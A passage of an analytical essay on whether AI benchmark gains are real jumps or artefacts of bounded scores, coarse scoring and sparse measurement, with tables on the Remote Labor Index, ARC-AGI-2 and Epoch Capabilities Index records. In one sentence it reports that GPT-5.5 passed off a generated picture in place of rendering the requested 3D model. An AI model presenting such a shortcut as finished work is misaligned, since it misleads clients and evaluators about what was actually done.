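The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. But the July score comes from the standard harness and the September score from the adapter. When both models use the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the change of harness accounts for about 37 of the 92 points. The remaining 55 points are at least seven standard errors, far too many for the choice of games to explain. They could still reflect a steep climb rather than a jump, and Claude Opus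 5 scored 30.16% in late July, between the two GPT scores.

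## What do scores limited to 0% and 100% do to the shape of progress?

Benchmark scores can make steady progress look like a breakthrough even when they contain no noise. They can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so steady growth in ability produces an S-shaped curve. The score hardly moves while the test is too hard, climbs steeply when the model can do about half of it, and levels off when few questions remain unsolved.

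Scores near 0% and 100% hide real differences between models. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two OpenAI models on an older set of visual puzzles and a harder new one. o3 scored 53% and o3-mini 34.5% on the older set, but both scored 3% on the new one. Epoch AI points out that models now improve so fast that they spend little time in the informative middle of a test's range.

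### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes this curve with three numbers. A model has an ability $C$. A benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, also called its discrimination. The expected score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each extra unit of ability adds about $\alpha\,p(1-p)$ to a score of $p$, and this gain is largest at 50%. At 5%, the same increase in ability adds only about a fifth as much as it does at 50%.

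How steeply a score rises depends on how similar the questions are in difficulty. Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever its ability exceeds the question's difficulty. Its score is then the share of questions with difficulty below its ability. If all the questions were equally hard, the score would jump from 0% to 100% when the model's ability passed that level, even if the ability grew smoothly. If the difficulties were widely spread, the score would climb slowly.

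Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes ($\alpha$). The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine-learning test in which models submit working code, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If the difficulties of a benchmark's tasks follow the bell-shaped distribution that produces exactly this S-curve, their standard deviation is $1.81/\alpha$, or about 23 ECI points for WeirdML and 9 for ARC-AGI. The table shows how a steady gain of 14 ECI points a year would change each score.

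| Time | Ability (ECI) | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 117.4 | 10% | 0.3% |
| After 1 year | 131.4 | 25% | 5% |
| After 2 years | 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| After 3 years | 159.4 | 75% | 95% |
| After 4 years | 173.4 | 90% | 99.7% |

Ability grows by the same amount every year, but ARC-AGI gains 5 points in the first year and 45 in the second. Gaps between releases add to this unevenness. With one new model every six months, a single release could take ARC-AGI from 32% to 68% but WeirdML only from 43% to 57%.

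Some tests have a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. Guessing gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. For its index based on WeirdML, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. On a test with a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 30% becomes about 7%.

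### Log-odds and the Remote Labor Index

Solving the equation for ability turns the S-curve back into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\,(C-D)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. If the model holds, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds on the same test, whatever the starting ability.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference the conversion can make. The index contains 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare what an AI agent produces with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The score is the share of projects that pass.

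The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. The two gains are similar in percentage points (18.8 and 20.0), but the first is more than twice as large in log-odds (about 2.35 versus 0.96). The odds of success rose about tenfold in the first and 2.6-fold in the second.

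Mazeika and colleagues already use a scale of this kind, because they also rate agents with Elo scores, the chess rating system in which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The two gains convert to about 409 and 166 Elo points.

Mazeika and colleagues reserved 230 of the projects for scoring, but the published percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 240. The next table uses those success counts to estimate the sampling error. Its middle rows come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index.

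| Agent or model | Successes | Score | Standard error, points | Log-odds | Standard error, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1.0 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | 1.3 | −3.14 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 1.8 | −2.40 | 0.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 2.4 | −1.67 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% | 2.6 | −1.31 | 0.16 |
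| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | 3.2 | −0.35 | 0.13 |

Sampling error can't explain the last step. The standard error of the difference between the last two scores is 4.1 points if we treat them as independent, so the 20-point gain is 4.8 standard errors. Both models attempted the same projects, so a paired comparison would probably make the gain look more certain. Even if the two models had succeeded on entirely different projects, which is very unlikely, the gain would still be about four standard errors.

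The last step is still the largest in the table when measured in log-odds, but it is only 1.3 times the next largest, compared with 2.7 times in points.

Whether the November step looks like a break from the trend also depends on the unit. The best score rose by about 1.8 points a month between October 2025 and the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, then by about 5.1 points a month until Fable 5.2. In log-odds, the two rates are nearly equal, at about 0.27 and 0.26 a month. The match is partly luck, given the errors in the table, but the data are compatible with steady growth in log-odds over the whole period. On that trend, the best score in September would have been about 30%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 20.8%, so part of the November step looks like a return to the trend.

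Changes in the test setup also affect this trend. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent software, allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Some of the early rise probably reflects better tools rather than better models. The Center also set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Anthropic's table has no error bars, and it lists Fable 5.2 at "high" effort but most other models at their highest available setting.

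### Noise near the limits

The standard error of a score in percentage points shrinks near 0% and 100%, while the error in log-odds grows. For $n$ unrelated questions, the error in log-odds is approximately

$$SE_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

One extra success would have raised the log-odds of the best agent in October 2025 by 0.16, but it would raise those of Fable 5.2 by less than 0.02. A large gain in log-odds near 0% can therefore come from a few extra successes, so anyone looking for jumps has to compare each gain with the error at that score.

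Grading mistakes also matter more near 0%. Suppose evaluators wrongly accept 1% of failed projects. Correcting for this would reduce an observed score of 2.5% to about 1.5%, which lowers the log-odds by 0.5. At 41.3%, the same correction lowers the log-odds by less than 0.03.

Grading errors can grow as models improve. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on older models. Human evaluators accepted 8.3% of Opus 4.8's work, but the AI judge accepted 18.8%. The older models had averaged 3.3%, so the switch would have roughly doubled the gain over them in log-odds. In one case, GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture with an image generator instead of rendering its own 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

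### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have covered almost the whole S-curve. The best models scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's post on that model. The gain of 93 percentage points, or 6.6 units of log-odds, is far larger than the sampling error for a test set of 120 tasks, the size given in *ARC Prize 2025*.

The size of the gain in log-odds is uncertain, however. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as essentially noise, because a system can solve a few puzzles with crude rules or by accident. The gain was 7.7 units if the true starting score was 1%, but 6.1 if it was 5%. The same difference in starting score changes the gain by only four percentage points.

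The record also passed through intermediate scores. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model, while a system that refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. Among commercial models, the record rose by about five percentage points a month both before and after that December. In log-odds, the pace fell from about 0.4 to 0.3 a month, although sampling error could explain the difference.

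Faisal reports that the winning score in the annual ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. That is a gain of 3.5 units of log-odds, similar to the 3.6 that the commercial record gained in the eleven months after December 2025.

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 looks steady in percentage points but perhaps appears to be slowing slightly in log-odds. On the Remote Labor Index, progress appears to be accelerating in percentage points but looks steady in log-odds.

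### How the ECI joins benchmarks

Converting scores to log-odds can correct the shape of one test's curve, but scores near 0% or 100% still provide little information about ability, and a score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. The ECI addresses this by combining tests of different difficulty.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a newer one scores 90% on that test and 10% on a hard one, and a third scores 50% on the hard test. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the second model is 22 points above the first and 22 points below the third. The third is 44 points above the first, although no test included both.

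In practice, Epoch AI has to estimate every ability, difficulty and slope at once. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so many comparisons depend on chains of this kind. The method uses no release dates or computing budgets, so it does not assume the steady growth that appears in its results.

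Test scores alone can't determine the ability scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The predicted scores would stay the same if we added 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both the zero point and the unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These two models therefore have no error bars, and the other models' error bars show the uncertainty in their positions relative to these two.

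The current version also allows the noise to depend on the level of the score. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 points around 50%, they are expected to vary by about 4.4 points around 5%. The smaller variation around 5% nevertheless corresponds to a larger error in ability. With ARC-AGI's slope, that error is about 4.4 ECI points, compared with 1.9 at 50%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, and it moves scores of 0% and 100% slightly inward so that they convert to finite values.

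The most questionable assumption is that a single number can describe a model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the fitted scores explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A large gain on one benchmark may therefore come from specialisation. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

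The scale is also least certain near the frontier, where a jump would matter most. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve. According to the paper, this probably makes the estimated difficulties too high. Later results can revise these estimates, and a model's ECI can change without any new tests of that model.

### Which unit is right?

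Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that equal distances on the ECI represent equal amounts of progress. Replace every ability $C$ with $A=e^C$ and every difficulty $D$ with $B=e^D$. The expected score becomes

$$p=\frac{A^\alpha}{A^\alpha+B^\alpha}$$

The two scales give identical predictions, so no set of scores can be evidence for one over the other. But steady growth in $C$ is exponential growth in $A$.

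The choice of scale can change how large a step looks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear but arbitrary, and notes that other quantities need not be linear in it. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At that rate, two successive gains of ten points would take a model from one-hour tasks to four-hour and then sixteen-hour tasks. The two steps are equal on the ECI, but the second is four times as large in hours.

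The time horizon is measured in hours, which people understand and may find a more natural unit, but it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer.

A smooth change of units can't remove a true jump or create one. However, AI researchers see only separate releases, so they have to judge each step by its size compared with the others, which depends on the unit. The choice of unit matters far more for AI scores, which often cross most of their range within a year or two, than for share prices, where a 1% move looks almost the same in prices as in their logarithms.

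For some purposes, though, the raw score is the right unit. Someone who pays for freelance work cares how many projects an agent can complete to an acceptable standard. On the Remote Labor Index, the rise from 2.5% to 21.3% added 45 acceptable projects, and the rise from 21.3% to 41.3% added 48. If the projects are worth about the same, these gains are almost equally useful to that client, even though the first is much larger in log-odds. For a client who would use AI only if it could complete a third of the projects, a single release made it worth using.

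A rise from 95% to 99% adds only four points, but it cuts failures by four-fifths. For someone who has to find and fix every failure, this could matter more than a 20-point rise in the middle of the scale.

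## Do sudden gains with model scale disappear under finer measurement?

The best-known claim that AI abilities appear suddenly concerns model size, not release dates. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could predict such gains by extrapolating from smaller models.

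They also suspected that the scoring was partly responsible. On six tests, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, but their scores stayed flat. Later researchers therefore measured these abilities more finely, with partial credit, more attempts at each question and many more training runs. Most of the jumps they examined then appeared as steep but continuous increases, though a few remained jumps.

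### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a smooth gain look abrupt

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed sudden gains with scale mainly to the choice of score. A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the expected score is $p^L$.

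Schaeffer and colleagues linked $p$ to model size through the loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It tends to fall smoothly as models grow, and if it follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, then

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad p^L = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The table shows what happens to an answer of ten tokens as $p$ rises.

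| Chance of getting each token right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% | about 0% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% | about 0% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% | about 0% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 60% removes one wrong token on average, as does raising it from 80% to 90%. If token errors are independent and an answer counts only when every token is correct, the first improvement adds half a percentage point to the whole-answer score and the second adds 24.

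A large gap in size between models can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. In March 2023, OpenAI offered outsiders GPT-3 models with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Suppose that the loss halves each time a model grows tenfold, and that the 6.7-billion-parameter model gets 70% of tokens right. The largest model then gets 87.5% right, and the score for ten-token answers rises from 2.8% to 26% with no model in between.

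### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only completely correct answers counted, the scores on longer answers rose suddenly with model size, as in the earlier reports. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct each one. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

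Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of these came from just two of its 39 scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. When they rescored the LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, the jumps disappeared. But the 92% figure only describes where the claims came from, so it doesn't show that all of those jumps would vanish under another score, or that the rest are real.

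They also created jumps on purpose. In a series of image models, the share of handwritten characters classified correctly rose steadily with model size. When a model got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, an "emergent" ability appeared. This shows that scoring can create a false jump, but not that it created any particular reported jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second explanation is that many tests have too few questions to tell a weak model from a useless one. This resembles the noise problem in prices more closely than their first explanation does. In the table above, a model that gets 0.6% of whole answers right is more likely than not to score zero on 100 questions. When they generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model did better than chance, even when only completely correct answers counted. This evidence is more convincing than the results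 from changing the score, because they kept the original standard of success and only measured performance more precisely.

With at least 220 tests, about 40 scores and about ten families of models, BIG-Bench also has nearly 90,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the emergent abilities reported so far might be a mirage, but they didn't claim that such abilities can't exist.

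### Sampling until a model succeeds

Writing thousands of new questions is often impractical, but a model can attempt the same question thousands of times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method in which a model samples answers to a question until $r$ are correct. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to one or two and gave up on a question after about 100,000 attempts.

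They trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the small models succeeded only about once in 100,000 attempts, which an ordinary test would record as zero, but success rates rose steadily with model size. One of the tests, which asks for the film that a string of emoji represents, had been a standard example of an emergent ability.

The success rates on three tests roughly followed the curve

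$$\text{success rate} \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

with a positive $\alpha$ this time. It has the same form as the $p^L$ model. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to individual questions in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. On a programming test they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. The emoji prediction was much less accurate, at 0.311% against an actual 0.261%. Both were also short extrapolations, to a model only 1.6 times the size of the largest one they had used.

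The estimator is biased upward when $r$ is one, because an early lucky success produces a very high estimate and an unlucky run can't produce one below zero to balance it. If the true success rate on a question is one in a thousand, the average estimate is about seven times too high. With $r=2$ the average estimate is still about twice the true rate, but using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead removes the bias. The bias changes gradually with the true success rate, so it can distort a growth rate but can't produce a sudden jump.

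Some smooth curves were still unpredictable. On five of eight tests of learning unusual patterns from examples, success rates rose faster with size than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues show that requiring several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If success at each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits overall success, so growth slows. They suggest that a model contains competing mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data well, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models. If they are right, even perfect measurements of small models could mislead a forecaster, because the better mechanism would hardly affect those models' results.

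PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests like MMLU, because lucky guesses hide any rare successes that come from real ability.

### Why whole answers still matter

Partial credit can reward answers that are useless to users. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 to the correct answer, 38, but neither is useful. He also wrote that a smooth measure helps forecasters only if it lets them predict the score they care about, and that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Hu and colleagues' predictions later in 2023 provided some evidence that it could, though only for small models.

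The computer scientist Boaz Barak defends scoring whole answers on similar grounds in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. An athlete in training may jump only a little higher each week, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like a series of hurdles, because one mistake in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. Schaeffer and colleagues could break arithmetic into digits, but for many tasks nobody knows in advance what the right parts are. An accurate forecast of a model's loss may therefore not show which new tasks it will be able to do.

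Both arguments explain why a steep rise can matter as much as a jump, but neither shows that the underlying ability jumped.

Wei also has evidence that finer scores don't always remove the sudden change. On a test of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve bends sharply at a certain model size, and several partial-credit scores rise suddenly at the same size as the exact-match score. He accepts that accuracy might rise smoothly if researchers could test enough model sizes. But he argues that performance stays flat up to some size and then starts to climb, so the climb can't be predicted from the flat part. In time-series terms, this pattern is a trend break rather than a jump.

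### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found trend breaks of this kind by plotting test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested copies saved during training. Models of different sizes got about the same scores at the same loss. Scores improved from the beginning on eight of the twelve tests. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

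A smaller model can reach the same loss with more training, so size matters less in itself. A size threshold can still appear if every model trains on the same amount of text, because only those above a certain size get below 2.2. That figure applies only to Du and colleagues' training text and way of splitting it into tokens. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reported a broadly similar pattern in models that had to recall earlier parts of a sequence. Nearly all model sizes acquired the ability at a similar loss, although the larger ones needed fewer training examples.

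Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the threshold. On the two exams, the probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat and began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score did improve before that point, but this was misleading. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

$$0.75^2 + 3\times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

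and before the threshold the models did no better than this. They had become less overconfident in their guesses without learning which answers were right. Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth Brier scores for LaMDA might partly reflect the same thing, so their arithmetic results are stronger evidence that jumps can vanish.

### One training run or hundreds

All the results so far rely on one or a few models of each size. Two models of the same size can perform differently because the random seed determines their starting parameters and the order of their training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the 40-digit numbers and one that mostly failed.

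Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of answers right. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, as did their average score. Whether a researcher who trained one model of each size saw a sudden jump would probably have depended on the random seeds.

A gradual rise in the chance of a successful training run can look like a sudden jump in scores. As a simplified example, suppose a successful run scores 80%, a failed one scores zero, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises by 16 points at each step, from 8% to 72%. But if someone trains one model of each size, there is a 57% chance that the scores will jump once from zero to 80% and stay there. In most of the other cases, the scores go both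 up and down.

Testing the same models on more questions would not smooth out this jump, because the difference between the runs is real. Averaging over seeds shows how the odds of success depend on model size, which is what a forecaster needs before training. Unlike pre-averaging prices, it doesn't recover an underlying value, because a model with average ability may not exist. After training, a user has one particular model that either can or can't do the task.

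The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the groups. They found the same in a language model with half a billion parameters. To save compute, they randomised its last layers 80 times instead of training it from scratch each time, then trained each version further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more, and the loss also split into groups, more clearly than chance would explain. Above 20%, nearly all runs did at least about as well as guessing. However, a model that scores zero on a multiple-choice exam does worse than one that guesses, and most of the difference came from whether a model had learned to answer in the required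 format, not from what it knew.

One change remained abrupt across the whole population of runs. In the addition task, highly successful models appeared suddenly when the number of layers rose from two to three. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. It can't be measured more finely because a model can't have two and a half layers, much as a share price can't move by less than the smallest permitted step. The threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so anyone who trained only one model of each size would probably overestimate it.

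### Sudden learning within a training run

Models may split into two groups because they learn some skills suddenly, at unpredictable times. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such moments in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints of each training run. They tested models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size, on simple tasks such as repeating a string of numbers or continuing a numbered list. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the right next token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed, but larger models tended to learn earlier, and some small models never learned.

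This would explain why Zhao and colleagues found that the odds of learning a skill rise gradually with model size. If larger models tend to learn a skill sooner and every run stops after the same number of steps, more of the larger models will have learned it by the end.

Baherwani and colleagues also found a cause inside the models. A language model predicts the next token by giving different weights to earlier tokens, and this attention pattern changed when the ability appeared. Copying up to 16 of the new patterns into the checkpoint before the jump recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the ability depended on a real change inside the model and not just on the scoring.

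The change may not have been instantaneous. Later checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so a rise that took a few hundred steps would still look like a jump. Probabilities are also bounded, so a steady rise in log-odds can produce a steep S-curve. In a separate experiment on a small artificial task, one of the apparent jumps took place somewhere between steps 2,500 and 3,000. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar change, very fast but not instantaneous, at around steps 230 to 250 in all five training runs of a small model.

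Sparse checkpoints can also make separate changes look like one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reported that a language model seemed to acquire several skills at the same time, but noted that this might be because the checkpoints were further apart at that stage of training.

A change that looks sudden in the loss can look gradual in a measurement taken inside the model. Barak describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained a network to tell whether the sum of certain hidden inputs was odd or even. Its errors and loss fell suddenly, but its weights on the relevant inputs had been growing gradually.

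Finer measurement can also reveal sudden gains that a coarser measure hides. The overall training loss averages over so many skills that sudden progress in one of them barely shows. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss by individual example and then by direction of change in the model's parameters. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their loss curves revealed only which digit the model was predicting. The finer breakdown also revealed when it learned to carry. However, they located each breakthrough at the moment of greatest acceleration, which even a gradual curve has, so the timing helps identify a skill but is weaker evidence that the model learned it suddenly.

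An ordinary benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, which would make many of these small steps look like a gradual rise. Baherwani and colleagues tracked one prompt at a time partly because the same model learned to handle different examples of a task at different times.

### Which steps remain?

| Apparent jump | Finer measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic, by model size | Partial credit, or more questions (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Smooth improvement |
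| Naming films from emoji, by model size | Up to 100,000 attempts per question (Hu and colleagues) | Smooth improvement |
| MMLU and C-Eval, by training loss | Probability of the right option (Du and colleagues) | Trend break, then a gradual climb |
| Adding longer numbers, by model size | 200 training runs per size (Zhao and colleagues) | Mostly gradual change in the odds, with an abrupt minimum size |
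| Copying and similar skills, during training | Probability of the right token at successive checkpoints (Baherwani and colleagues) | Still abrupt between checkpoints |

The evidence against jumps is strongest for tasks that require an exact answer several tokens long, because more questions or more attempts can reveal progress without changing the standard of success. The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all. The remaining cases are mostly trend breaks, differences between training runs, or very fast changes during a single run. Apart from the case of a minimum number of layers, none clearly shows an ability that jumps at a particular model size.

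The studies that used many seeds or closely spaced checkpoints covered only small models and mostly simple skills. Training a leading model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how much such models vary between seeds. If some abilities vary a lot, a sudden gain between two releases could come partly from a lucky training run. Retesting the two models would only confirm the gain, and showing how much of it was luck would take another training run.

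## Has the AI frontier jumped by more than trend and noise allow?

Only one rise in the AI frontier since early 2023 is clearly too large for trend and noise to explain. In the second half of 2024, the first reasoning models raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by almost 13 points, compared with about three expected from the earlier trend. The rise came in two steps three months apart, and the index has no scores for reasoning models released in between, so it may have been a fast climb rather than a jump. The case for a jump is weaker for GPT-4, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2.

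### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI publishes a score and a 90% interval for each model on the index. The table lists every model that set a new record on release, based on data from 1 September 2026.

| Record-setting model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | Step from last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 |
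| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 |
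| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
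| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

The steps to o1-mini and o1 make up 35% of the whole rise. No other step exceeds 3.2 points.

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the 13 reasoning models and another to the models without reasoning that led their own group, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The slopes are 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. No reasoning model is more than 2.2 points from the reasoning line, and the typical distance is 1.2 points. Independent errors of the size implied by the published intervals would alone produce a scatter of about 1.4 points, so jumps aren't needed to explain the scatter. Small jumps could still have happened, because errors shared between models add no scatter and because a series of records leaves out every model that didn't set one.

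The older line fits less well, with GPT-4 3.2 points above it and the next record, almost a year later, 2.7 points below. A line fitted only to the nine non-reasoning models after GPT-4 rises by about 11 points a year. Much of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year therefore comes from the flat year after GPT-4, and models without reasoning were already improving quickly during 2024.

For each line, Epoch AI also calculates a range in which the next record should fall 90% of the time. It re-estimates the whole index 500 times on resampled data, fits the line again each time, and adds the scatter of models around the line. The probability that a record at date $t$ scores below $x$ is the average of the 500 results:

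$$P(x,t)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{500}T_k\!\left(\frac{x-m_k(t)}{s_k}\right)$$

Re-estimate $k$ gives a straight line whose value at date $t$ is $m_k(t)$, with a typical scatter of $s_k$ around it. $T_k$ is Student's t-distribution, a version of the normal distribution with heavier tails for small samples. In June 2026 the range ran from 3 points below the reasoning line to 5 points above it. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the index itself.

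Because the range is so wide, a change of pace would take a long time to detect. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year on 9 June 2026, a typical record would have crossed the upper limit about five months later. If progress had sped up by only 40%, it would have taken more than a year and a half. Fitting a new slope to several models at once would detect the change sooner, if their errors were largely independent.

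### Did progress accelerate or shift?

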